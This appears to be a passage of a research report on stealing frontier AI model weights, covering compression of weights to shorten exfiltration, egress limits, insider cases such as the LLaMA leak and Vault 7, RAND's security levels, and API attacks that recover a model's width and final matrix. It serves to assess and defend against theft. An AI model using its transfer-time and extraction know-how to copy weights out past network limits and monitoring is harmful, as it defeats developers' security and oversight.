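The largest model lost the least, but still lost 16 points on the harder test. Dadgarnia and colleagues found a smaller difference between model sizes in Llama 3.1. At about 2 bits per weight, the 8B model lost an average of 5.2 points across five tests, and the 70B model lost 3.4.

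The same group compressed Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model close to frontier size. Moonshot AI stores the model at about 4.5 bits per weight, and the group cut most of its experts to 2.13. The model largely kept its ability in mathematics and coding, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell from 89.3 to 76.6. For its successor, Kimi K2.6, the group used more varied sample text to guide the rounding, and the score fell only from 87.2 to 83.2. The models differ, so the sample text may not explain the whole improvement. In a controlled experiment on a smaller Qwen model, however, more varied text recovered six points on GPQA Diamond.

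Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, dispute the trend. They studied a narrow task in which a model picks the correct name from two in a sentence. A few of the model's components, called attention heads, retrieve the name. When Gupta and colleagues damaged those heads by storing them at 4 bits, the rest of the model made up for 45% of the damage in a model with 410 million parameters, but only 9% in one with 12 billion.

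Both findings could be true. Gupta and colleagues compared how well models of different sizes tolerate similar damage, while the other studies compared them at a similar number of bits. A large model may suffer less damage at 2 bits but tolerate a given amount of damage less well. The ability tests are more relevant to theft because they measure what the whole model can do, and they include much newer and larger models.

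In theory, weights could shrink below 1 bit each. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) describe a model by recording how to train it again. The model generates candidate training texts, and the file records only which ones a better model selected. At equal accuracy, larger models had shorter descriptions, some well under 1 bit per parameter. But rebuilding the model takes nearly as much computing as ordinary training, which a thief wants to avoid. Creating the file can also be prohibitively slow, and Qiu and colleagues offer the method mainly as a way to measure how much a model has learned.

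The best evidence suggests that a frontier model can be compressed to 2 to 3 bits per parameter and keep most of its ability. That copy would be five to eight times smaller than a 16-bit file, but half to three-quarters the size of a 4-bit file. Some developers already store their models at about 4 bits, as Moonshot AI does with Kimi K2.5. Brown and colleagues measure all their reductions from 16 bits, so their 16-fold reduction would be fourfold from a 4-bit file.

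### Making weights harder to compress or easier to trace

To try to make a model resist compression, Brown and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on another 100 million tokens with a penalty for similarities between rows of weights, since compression can exploit them. This made the weights 3 to 10% harder to compress. If the file grew by the same proportion, a 12-day transfer would take at most another day or so.

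They also tested regularly rearranging the weights, a defence Greenblatt had suggested too. They found a way to undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little compute. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the defence may still slow a thief down.

The defence they favoured was a forensic watermark, a hidden label in the weights. Their label holds 128 bits, enough to record when and where the developer made a particular copy. It consists of tiny changes to many weights in one layer, and adding it took a tenth of a second on one GPU. After further training on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the stored bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole label.

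A watermark lets a developer that gets hold of a stolen copy prove where it came from and find out which server leaked. It does not stop or slow the theft, and a thief who runs the model in private may never expose the weights to inspection. The test was also gentler than a real theft might be. Brown and colleagues did not deliberately try to remove the watermark, and their own repairs used 50 million to 1 billion tokens. Heavy compression discards fine detail in the weights, where the watermark sits.

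### What a smaller file does to transfer time

This example uses the same assumed model with 1.8 trillion parameters, behind an egress limit of 0.3 TB a day. That limit suits a service with 100 million users that compresses its text to a tenth of its original size. For each size of copy, the table gives the time a thief would need to extract it using the whole connection, and the evidence that it would still be useful.

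| Bits per parameter | File size | Time to send | Evidence about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 TB | 12 days | Original model |
| 4 | 0.9 TB | 3 days | Common format for serving, with little loss |
| 2.5 | 0.56 TB | 45 hours | No measurable loss on long coding tasks in a 27B model |
| 2.13 | 0.48 TB | 38 hours | Losses of 4 to 13 points on science questions in trillion-parameter models |
| 1.15 | 0.26 TB | 21 hours | Small loss on MMLU in a repaired 1.5B model; reasoning untested |
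| 0.1 | 0.02 TB | 2 hours | Closeness of the weights only |

In their own estimate, Brown and colleagues assume a stealthier thief, who controls 200,000 customer accounts and hides data in a tenth of what those accounts receive. They say compression cuts the time needed for the theft from months to days. They assume the file can be made 32 times smaller, to 0.5 bits per parameter, which is below any level they tested on the 7B model. The claim also assumes a service that sends each user an image a day, for which their figures give 118 days for the full file and about 4 for the compressed one. For a service that sends only text, the same figures give about 16 years for the full file and about six months for the compressed one.

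Even so, compression could make theft through the text service much more likely to succeed. If the chance of detection is 0.1% each day, as Brown and colleagues assume, a thief sending the full file would have about a 0.25% chance of finishing unnoticed. Sending a 2-bit copy would take about two years and raise that chance to 47%.

A developer therefore cannot safely set its limit by the size of the file on its own disks. A limit that delays the theft of a 16-bit file by 24 days would delay the theft of a 2-bit copy by only three days. To restore the 24-day delay, the developer would have to cut the limit to an eighth, which may be too low for its customers' traffic.

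## Thefts that a network limit does not stop

All the transfer times above assume that the weight file leaves over a connection where the developer can count the traffic. Someone who copies the file to a portable drive and walks out of the building sends nothing over that connection. Good portable drives can copy at 1 GB per second. At that speed, the assumed 3.6 TB file takes an hour, and a version compressed to 2.13 bits per parameter takes eight minutes. Under a network limit of 0.3 TB a day, the full file would take 12 days to send and the compressed version would take 38 hours.

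Weights can also leave the network with the developer's permission. A developer that runs its model on a cloud company's servers puts copies there, and some developers send weights to outside researchers or to customers who run the model themselves. The limit on the developer's own network does not apply to those copies.

### A copy given to approved researchers

In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of four language models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply to download the weights, and Meta approved applications case by case. According to CyberScoop, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan in early March. Copies soon spread over BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file to one another. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Fortune, 2023) quotes Vice calling it the first time a major technology company's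 proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

The programmer shawwn reports in *llama-dl* that the four models total 235 GB, about what the formula gives at 16 bits per parameter, and that he downloaded them in 98 minutes. He used a personal link that Meta had sent to the leaker, who had apparently shared it by accident along with the files. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours after shawwn publicised it, but other copies were already circulating. One commenter had quantised the largest model to 8 bits and was running it on a single rented GPU for $1.50 an hour.

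A limit on Meta's outgoing data would not have stopped the leak, because Meta meant to send the file and the recipient passed it on over another network. In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved and what it had done to stop them from spreading the weights (U.S. Senate, 2023). A Meta spokesperson had acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

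LLaMA is evidence of how weights escape once outsiders hold them, but it is of little use for judging how hard it is to steal a closed model from its developer. RAND's count of leaked frontier models ends in 2024, and a short public list is weak evidence that such thefts are rare. RAND noted that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many national security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

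### Terabytes taken by insiders

Intelligence agencies guard their networks closely but have still lost large amounts of data to their own staff. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing material about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had stolen at least 180 GB, and as much as 34 TB, in spring 2016.

The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower one because nobody had monitored users' activity on that network, so investigators could not reconstruct the theft. The network also had no effective controls on removable media, and its users shared administrator passwords. The CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The task force added that if the thief had given the data to a hostile state instead, the agency might still not have known.

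The thief was Joshua Schulte, a software developer. The Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes how he secretly opened an administrator session before his managers took away his privileges. On 20 April 2016, after his colleagues had left the office, he used that session to restore his privileges, copy the backups of the tool archives and delete hundreds of log files. He later sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks from his home computer. The department did not explain how he got the files home, so the case is not proof that he carried them out on a disk.

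If Schulte took 34 TB, he took the equivalent of nine copies of the assumed 3.6 TB weight file. If he took 180 GB, one copy would have fit only if compressed to 0.8 bits per parameter, well below the 2 to 3 bits at which a frontier model probably keeps most of its ability. We can safely conclude that one insider took hundreds of gigabytes, and possibly much more, without being noticed.

The largest figure in any of these cases comes from the prosecution of Harold Martin, a contractor who worked at several agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). In August 2016, investigators searched his home and car and seized dozens of computers and storage devices, including external hard drives, optical discs and USB drives. The *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) estimated that the devices held "conservatively, fifty terabytes" of data.

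That early estimate covered everything on the devices, and officials made it before they had worked out where the data came from or how much was classified. When a judge sentenced Martin in 2019, the US attorney told the Associated Press (2019) that prosecutors had revised the estimate "significantly downward". He gave no new figure and said there was no evidence that Martin had sent classified information to anyone.

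The duration of Martin's thefts is better established than their size. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he admitted taking paper and digital documents from secure sites between the late 1990s and August 2016. The department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced* describes another case, in which Nghia Pho kept "massive troves" of classified material at home.

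Someone stealing weights could not work quite like Martin, who took documents that were each useful alone. The thief would need most of a weight file before any of it was useful, and would need it before the model was out of date. But copying the file to a portable drive could take an hour, while Martin collected documents for two decades.

### Which attacks a network limit affects

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a developer's weights, and found that attackers had already used the vast majority against other targets. It grouped the vectors into nine categories by method. The last column below covers how the weights would then get out.

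| RAND's category | Vectors | Example | Effect of a network limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw | Slows the transfer |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into revealing a password | Slows the transfer, unless the credentials allow the thief to change the limit |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Forging the tokens that prove who a user is | Slows the transfer, with the same exception |
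| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a forgotten copy | Helps only if that copy is behind the limit |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Tampering with machine-learning software | Slows the three that run code; does little about the two that use the model's answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching an isolated network through a USB stick | Does nothing if the data leaves on the stick |
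| Physical access | 7 | Breaking into a data centre | Does nothing if the thief leaves with a disk |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromising a supplier | Depends on what the supplier can reach |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing or blackmailing an employee | Does nothing if the employee carries out a disk |

A network limit therefore has a clear effect on 15 of the 38 vectors. That count doesn't measure how much risk the limit removes, because some vectors are far more common than others. Criminals send deceptive emails by the million, while a military takeover of a data centre, also on the list, would be extraordinary. A limit does slow digital break-ins, which are a large part of the threat.

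Training leaves many copies of a model because developers save it repeatedly as it trains and researchers copy it for experiments. RAND warned that a security team may not know about all of these copies. It cited a 2023 case in which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 TB of confidential data to the public, including backups of employees' computers, through an access token with broader permissions than intended.

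Data can still leave a disconnected network. RAND cited research by the security company ESET that identified 17 families of malware, discovered over 15 years, that used USB devices to get into isolated networks. Data usually leaves such networks on USB drives too. One expert told RAND that classified networks that are tested for leaks had about 300 unintended communications a year.

Size does protect the weights against one unusual method of theft. Computers give off faint electrical, radio and sound signals, which spies have used to recover secrets. Many experts think this method is far too slow to steal a complete weight file. But a thief could use it to steal the key to an encrypted copy, because a key is tiny.

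RAND also defined five security levels (SL), each designed to stop a more capable group of attackers than the last. The table lists a few of the measures relevant to copying the weights or carrying them away.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Measures against copying |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights only on servers; monitoring of copies |
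| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Output limits in hardware; no devices near the weights |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

RAND introduced hardware limits on output only at SL4, after the main measures against insiders, and paired them with a ban on devices near the weights. The experts it interviewed had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use. The experts agreed much more about insiders, whom they generally considered a significant risk.

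### Insiders, cloud providers and ASL-3

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers fewer insiders than RAND's SL3. Under the standard, Anthropic promises strong protection against most theft attempts by criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees, and by states using broad, untargeted methods. It does not promise this protection against states that target Anthropic specifically, or against about ten other organisations with similar resources. In May 2025, the company also excluded the insiders best placed to copy the weights. It called them "sophisticated" insiders and defined them as those who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

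Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, asked how this applied to staff at the cloud companies that host Anthropic's models. Anthropic had promised in its policy to protect against corporate espionage teams. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run data centres and also compete in AI, and Habryka argued that an espionage team at one of these companies could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines if an executive backed it. He concluded that if ASL-3 did not protect against that, Anthropic was not keeping its promise.

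Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections extend to every environment where the company deploys its models, including the cloud, and that it had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partners. Habryka asked whether this meant that a provider could not extract the weights even with its executives' support. Clinton answered that the May update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern.

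Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said that Habryka's scenario was outside the policy's scope. He understood "insiders" to include people at other companies with authorised access, and cited guidance from the American cybersecurity agency CISA. Habryka thought this definition was too broad. He estimated that it would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He also thought that people who could only log in to the same machines would find it difficult to steal the weights.

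Habryka has the better argument about the wording, because the policy refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which is broader than permission to use the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he did not know why the policy was worded that way, and that he would push for a clarification or revision.

The size of the risk is harder to judge. Habryka estimated a roughly 6% chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worthwhile within the next year. Others replied that such a theft would be a serious crime and that the damage from getting caught would far outweigh the gain. Karnofsky said that, at the current level of AI capability, he worried mainly about terrorists, acting alone or in small groups, and that rival companies did not add much to that danger. Neither side offered public evidence of what a host's staff could technically do.

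A network limit is a weak defence here, because a host that controls the building and the cables can bypass it. Confidential computing is a more direct defence. The hardware keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it, so even the server's operator cannot easily read it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for large-scale commercial use.

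### What size does against someone inside the building

Greenblatt hoped that upload limits would force attackers to get past a data centre's physical security. The benefit depends on how strong that security is. Where staff can plug in a drive unobserved, the size of the weights delays a thief by an hour at most. If the developer bans devices, disables spare ports and has a second person watch anyone who works near the weights, a thief has to send the weights out over the network, where the upload limit makes a large file slow to steal.

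The weights are also too large for an insider to memorize, unlike a design idea. RAND's SL5 relies on this difference. Its rules for moving data should prevent even people with approved access from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

Compression weakens this protection too. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, about twice what the assumed model needs at 2.13 bits per parameter. A developer therefore cannot rely on searching people at the exit, and has to stop them from copying the weights to a device.

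The Vault 7 investigation provides some evidence that size can deter an insider. One folder on the network, called Gold, held the final versions of the CIA's tools and their source code. It was several terabytes, about the size of a frontier weight file. The CIA concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder, partly because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when Gold contained newer ones that were easier to use, and partly because the folder's size made it harder to export. But Gold was also better protected than the rest of the network, so nobody can say how much its size helped.

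## Recovering parameters through the API

All the thefts described so far involve copying the weight file. In parameter recovery, an outsider instead works out weights from the model's answers. Egress limits and bans on portable drives don't prevent this, because the file never moves. Researchers have recovered some small models completely this way, but no more than one layer of a commercial language model.

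### Exact recovery of small models

In 2016, Amazon and the company BigML both let users train simple models on their own data and query them online. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, trained models on these services and then tried to copy them from their answers alone. One kind of target was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and turns the sum into a probability:

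probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

The services reported this probability very precisely. Anyone who knows the inputs and the probability can work back to the sum in the brackets, so each answer gives one linear equation in the unknown weights. A model with 100 weights and a constant has 101 unknowns, so 101 answers are usually enough to find them all.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 650 queries and 70 seconds to copy one of their Amazon models, and 1,485 queries and 149 seconds for another. Copying two BigML decision trees, which classify an input through a series of tests, took 1,150 and 4,013 queries. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. When the API returned only the predicted category, without probabilities, other methods still matched several kinds of model on more than 99% of inputs, though they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

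Neural networks are harder to recover because each layer of weights acts on the output of the layer before it. Most exact methods rely on a component called a ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network follows straight lines that meet at sharp bends, and each bend is where one ReLU switches on or off. Researchers who locate a ReLU's bends precisely can work out the weights leading into it.

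*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2023) applied such a method to an image classifier with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) later identified problems that had stopped these methods from recovering weights beyond the third hidden layer, which suggests that the 2023 work was not a complete end-to-end recovery. The corrected method recovers deeper layers, but rounding errors still limit it.

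Researchers disagree about how hard it is to recover the parameters of networks that return only a label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented a method whose running time was supposed to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) objected that some units are almost always switched on, and that finding an input that switches them off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

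None of these methods works on a large language model. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists the reasons. Finding a bend requires changing the input by amounts like a millionth, but a customer can only replace one word with another. Language models also use smoother functions than ReLU and have components that the methods cannot handle, such as attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens. Their APIs return numbers with limited precision. They are also far larger: Qwen3.8 has two million times as many parameters as the image classifier.

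### Why a model's scores reveal its width

Carlini and colleagues started from the other end of the network, with the last layer, which gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, called a logit. It computes the scores by multiplying a table of weights, the final matrix, by a list of numbers that represents the text so far, the hidden vector:

logits = final matrix × hidden vector

The length of the hidden vector, called the model's hidden dimension or width, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

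The table illustrates this consequence with the logits of a toy model after three prompts. The model has a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two.

| Token | Row of the final matrix | Prompt A: hidden vector (3, 1) | Prompt B: hidden vector (1, 2) | Prompt C: hidden vector (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| bird | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
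| cow | (1, −2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |

The score for "bird" after prompt A, for instance, is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5.

An outsider who sees the scores, but not the matrix or the hidden vectors, can find the model's width by counting the independent columns of scores. The columns for prompts A and B are independent because neither is a multiple of the other. The column for prompt C is the sum of those two. A fourth prompt would also give a combination of A and B, perhaps twice A minus B, because the hidden vector has only two numbers. Five scores could in principle vary in five independent ways, but these vary in only two, so the model's width is two.

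In a real model too, the number of independent directions among the logits (their rank) never exceeds the width, however many prompts an outsider tries. With enough varied prompts, the rank normally equals the width.

Because of rounding errors, no column is an exact mixture of the others, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point where further directions suddenly became negligible. They first tested the method on open models. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047, and for LLaMA 65B it came at the correct width, 8,192. The result was clearly wrong only for GPT-2 Small, where they found 757 instead of 768. They attributed the difference to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

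### What they recovered from OpenAI's models

Commercial APIs did not return complete sets of logits, so Carlini and colleagues reconstructed them using API features that providers have since restricted. With OpenAI's permission, they tested five of the models it offered on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that all five model widths they recovered were correct.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final matrix |
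|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| Babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole final matrix only for Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in total. For the other three models, the researchers only estimated the cost of extracting it, to keep the weights secure. Of the two GPT-3.5-turbo versions they tested, the often-quoted figure of under $2,000 applies to the one that would be cheaper to attack. They deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models.

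An egress limit would not have prevented the recovery of Ada's matrix, which took fewer than 20 million queries. At 100 bytes per response, the output would total less than 2 GB, under a thousandth of the 3 TB of text that the assumed service with 100 million users sends out each day.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness and described it in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of scores from GPT-3.5-turbo and counted between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted responses would make the count too high. OpenAI has not publicly confirmed the guess.

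### What "up to symmetries" means

Carlini and colleagues say they recovered the final matrix "up to symmetries", which means that one kind of uncertainty remains. The scores depend only on the product of the matrix and the hidden vector. If every number in the matrix doubles and every number in the hidden vector halves, the scores stay the same. More generally, the columns of the matrix can be mixed together in any reversible way as long as the hidden vector changes to compensate:

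W × h = (W × G) × (G⁻¹ × h)

The model's scores are W × h, where W is the final matrix and h is the hidden vector. An outsider who sees only the scores cannot tell W from W × G, where G is any invertible square matrix with as many rows and columns as the model's width.

This leaves a small part of the information missing. Ada belonged to the GPT-3 family, whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens according to *CSV-Decode* (2025), so its final matrix would have about 51 million weights. The unknown G has about 1 million numbers, 2% as many. Carlini and colleagues chose the G that gave the best match and found a typical error of 0.0005 per weight for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. Random weights had an error of about 0.02 in their tests on open models.

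Carlini and colleagues showed that an outsider could in theory remove about half of the remaining uncertainty, but the cost rises steeply. Nearly all language models rescale the hidden vector to a standard length before the last step. In the toy model, this would place every hidden vector on a circle, which the matrix would stretch into an ellipse. An outsider can learn more about the matrix from the exact shape of the ellipse than from a count of directions.

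Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, recovered this shape for a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. They estimated that buying enough data would cost about $1,000 for Babbage-002, over $150,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo and over $16 million for a 70-billion-parameter model at GPT-4-turbo's prices. They also estimated that the calculation for the 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years with their program, but warned that this was a rough extrapolation from much smaller cases.

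### How little of the model it is

The size of the final matrix is easy to calculate:

share of all parameters = vocabulary × width ÷ total parameters

| Model | Vocabulary × width | Weights in the final matrix | Share of all parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 50,304 × 512 | 26 million | 37% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50,304 × 2,048 | 103 million | 7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 128,256 × 8,192 | 1.05 billion | 1.5% |
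| Qwen3.8 | 248,320 × 8,192 | 2.03 billion | 0.08% |

A method that recovers the final matrix gets a smaller share of a larger model because that matrix grows in proportion to the model's width, while each earlier layer grows roughly with the square of the width. Large models also have more layers, and mixture-of-experts models like Qwen3.8 have many sub-networks in each layer.

Even these percentages overstate what a rival would gain. When a customer types "The capital of France is", the earlier layers compute what should come next and put the result in the hidden vector. The final matrix only converts that vector into scores for "Paris" and every other token. Without the earlier layers, a rival has no hidden vectors to convert. If it trained its own model, that training would also produce a final matrix suited to the model's own hidden vectors. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical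 consequences" of learning this layer.

The attack in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) does not extend to the layers before the last one. Counting directions works because the last step is a plain matrix multiplication. Earlier layers contain nonlinear operations, and even one of these makes the method fail. In a blog post of the same title, the team answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the attack could be extended to a whole model.

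### What the scores disclose

Some developers keep the width secret, and it gives a hint of the model's size. Finlayson and colleagues noted that most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so GPT-3.5-turbo might use a similar number on each token. But they warned that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters in total. Among newer models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3.8 both have a width of 8,192, but Qwen3.8 has 34 times as many parameters.

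The scores can also identify a model. Two models with the same width almost never produce scores in the same set of directions, so a complete set of scores shows which model it came from. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on copies of Pythia-70M saved at different stages of training, and each set of scores fitted only the copy that had produced it. A customer could therefore notice if a provider quietly replaced its model. If the scores changed but the directions did not, the provider had probably changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. An auditor could also catch a company selling somebody else's open model as its own. For these reasons, Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might do better to leave the scores available.

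Knowing the directions also lets an outsider work out a full set of scores from a partial one. In the toy model, the score for "fish" is always the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog". Working out scores this way makes it cheaper to collect full sets for other purposes, including training a copy. Finlayson and colleagues considered the added harm small because these threats already existed.

### What providers changed

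These results describe the APIs of early 2024. Carlini and colleagues had the idea for the attack in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial language models. They warned the affected companies that December. After the usual 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both companies limited how the relevant features could be combined, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had never offered one of those features.

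Providers have since tightened access further. In autumn 2025, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to token probabilities, and only for a few models. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) describes a typical limit of 20 probabilities per token. Ellis, Wang and colleagues write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial APIs now return at most the probability of the token the model chose. The restrictions also affect customers who had used the same features for legitimate purposes, such as blocking unwanted words.

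### What researchers have recovered since

Ellis and colleagues tested how much an outsider could still learn under the tighter limits. They tried to estimate the width, number of layers and parameter count of 32 open models from the probability of the chosen token and the model's response time. Their width estimates were off by 23% on average and exactly right for four models. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and the parameter count were off by about 50% when they already had an accurate width. When they used their own width estimates, the error in the parameter count rose to about 65%.

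The researchers recovered no weights, and their estimates were expensive. A typical one took about 400 billion tokens, 12 to 190 times as many as the 2024 method needed. That many tokens would cost at least $1.2 million at Kimi K3's launch price for input. The largest model they tested had 30 billion parameters. They also describe a cheaper approach by another researcher, who estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it can reproduce. Either method would give a rival only a rough idea of the model's size.

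*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) recovered a complete final matrix by exploiting tiny rounding errors in the model's arithmetic, using only the tokens that the model chose and no probabilities. As in 2024, the recovered matrix was correct only up to an unknown mixing of its columns. It had 32,768 weights (512 by 64), and Qwen3.8's final matrix is about 62,000 times larger. The method also needs an API feature that most commercial providers have withdrawn, although common programs for serving open models still support it. A company that uses one of these programs to offer a private model may therefore be more exposed than the large providers.

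Other researchers have worked on the layers before the last. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which holds a large share of the weights. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, removed such blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and recovered close approximations of all or part of each one. The typical error in the copies' outputs was below 1% in high-precision arithmetic. At the lower precisions that real systems use, the error was below 5%, but no copy matched every stored weight.

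In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) did something similar with small image classifiers, recovering much of the structure of a block from 8,193 queries. When they replaced the original block with their copy, the classifier gave the same answer as before for more than 92% of images.

In both studies, the researchers could feed any numbers into a single block and read its exact output. A customer of a language model can only send text, which passes through many other layers before and after the block. Shi and Fu say working out a block's responses from the model's final output "remains unsolved". Hasan and Vassilev suggest direct access to a block could arise where a company runs different parts of a model on separate machines, so developers that do this have a reason to protect the connections between those machines.

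*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) also makes theoretical progress on when an outsider could recover the weights of attention components, but in a simplified setting without immediate practical implications. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that complete recovery was impractical for models with billions of parameters, and none of the 2026 experiments comes close to achieving it.

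*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) shows that if a model's scores across many texts have few enough independent directions, an algorithm with access to the scores can efficiently learn to imitate the model. The imitation behaves like the original but isn't a copy of its weights. As *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) points out, one model can match another's answers on a test even if nobody has recovered the other's weights. A rival that wants a model's abilities therefore doesn't need to recover its parameters, because it can train its own model on the answers.

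## Training a copy on a model's answers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, states in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that distillation transfers skills from a large teacher model to a smaller student "with minimal performance loss". Published experiments come close to that for some skills, such as competition mathematics, but fall well short for others.

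### How the student learns

During training, a language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. Developers first do this with trillions of tokens of mostly public text, a stage called pretraining, in which the model learns grammar, facts, programming and mathematics. They then continue with a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want, which is called fine-tuning.

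Distillation from answers usually means fine-tuning one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. The student's developer sends questions to the teacher and saves each question and its reply as a training example. The student learns to predict each reply token by token, from the question and the preceding part of the reply. Given a new question, it then tends to write the kind of reply the teacher would have written.

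### Full probabilities and plain text

A developer that distils its own model can give the student the teacher's probabilities for the next token as well as the teacher's words. The table shows some probabilities that a teacher might give to the next token after "The capital of Australia is", and what the student receives in each form of distillation.

| Next token | Learning from full probabilities | Learning from text |
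|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 90% | The teacher wrote this |
| located | 6% | Nothing |
| Sydney | 1% | Nothing |
| Vienna | 0.001% | Nothing |

With text alone, training reduces this error at each token:

error = −log(student's probability for the token that the teacher wrote)

With full probabilities, it reduces the same quantity averaged over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely the teacher thought each one:

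error = −sum of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

The student also learns from the second form that Sydney is a far more plausible mistake than Vienna. Some researchers think this extra detail is why distillation works so well, but there is no consensus.

API customers normally get only the text. They could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times, but that takes far more answers. For a vocabulary the size of Qwen3.8's, storing all the probabilities at two bytes each takes about half a megabyte per token, compared with four bytes for the token's text. The probabilities for a billion tokens would take about 500 TB, nearly 140 times the size of the assumed 3.6 TB weight file. An egress limit would therefore stop a rival from collecting full probabilities on that scale, even if the API offered them, but not from collecting the text.

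### Why the teacher's file size misleads

The weight file holds everything the teacher model needs to work, including the grammar and general knowledge it shares with most other large models. Anyone can download a pretrained student model that already has much of this, so the teacher's answers need to supply only what the student lacks.

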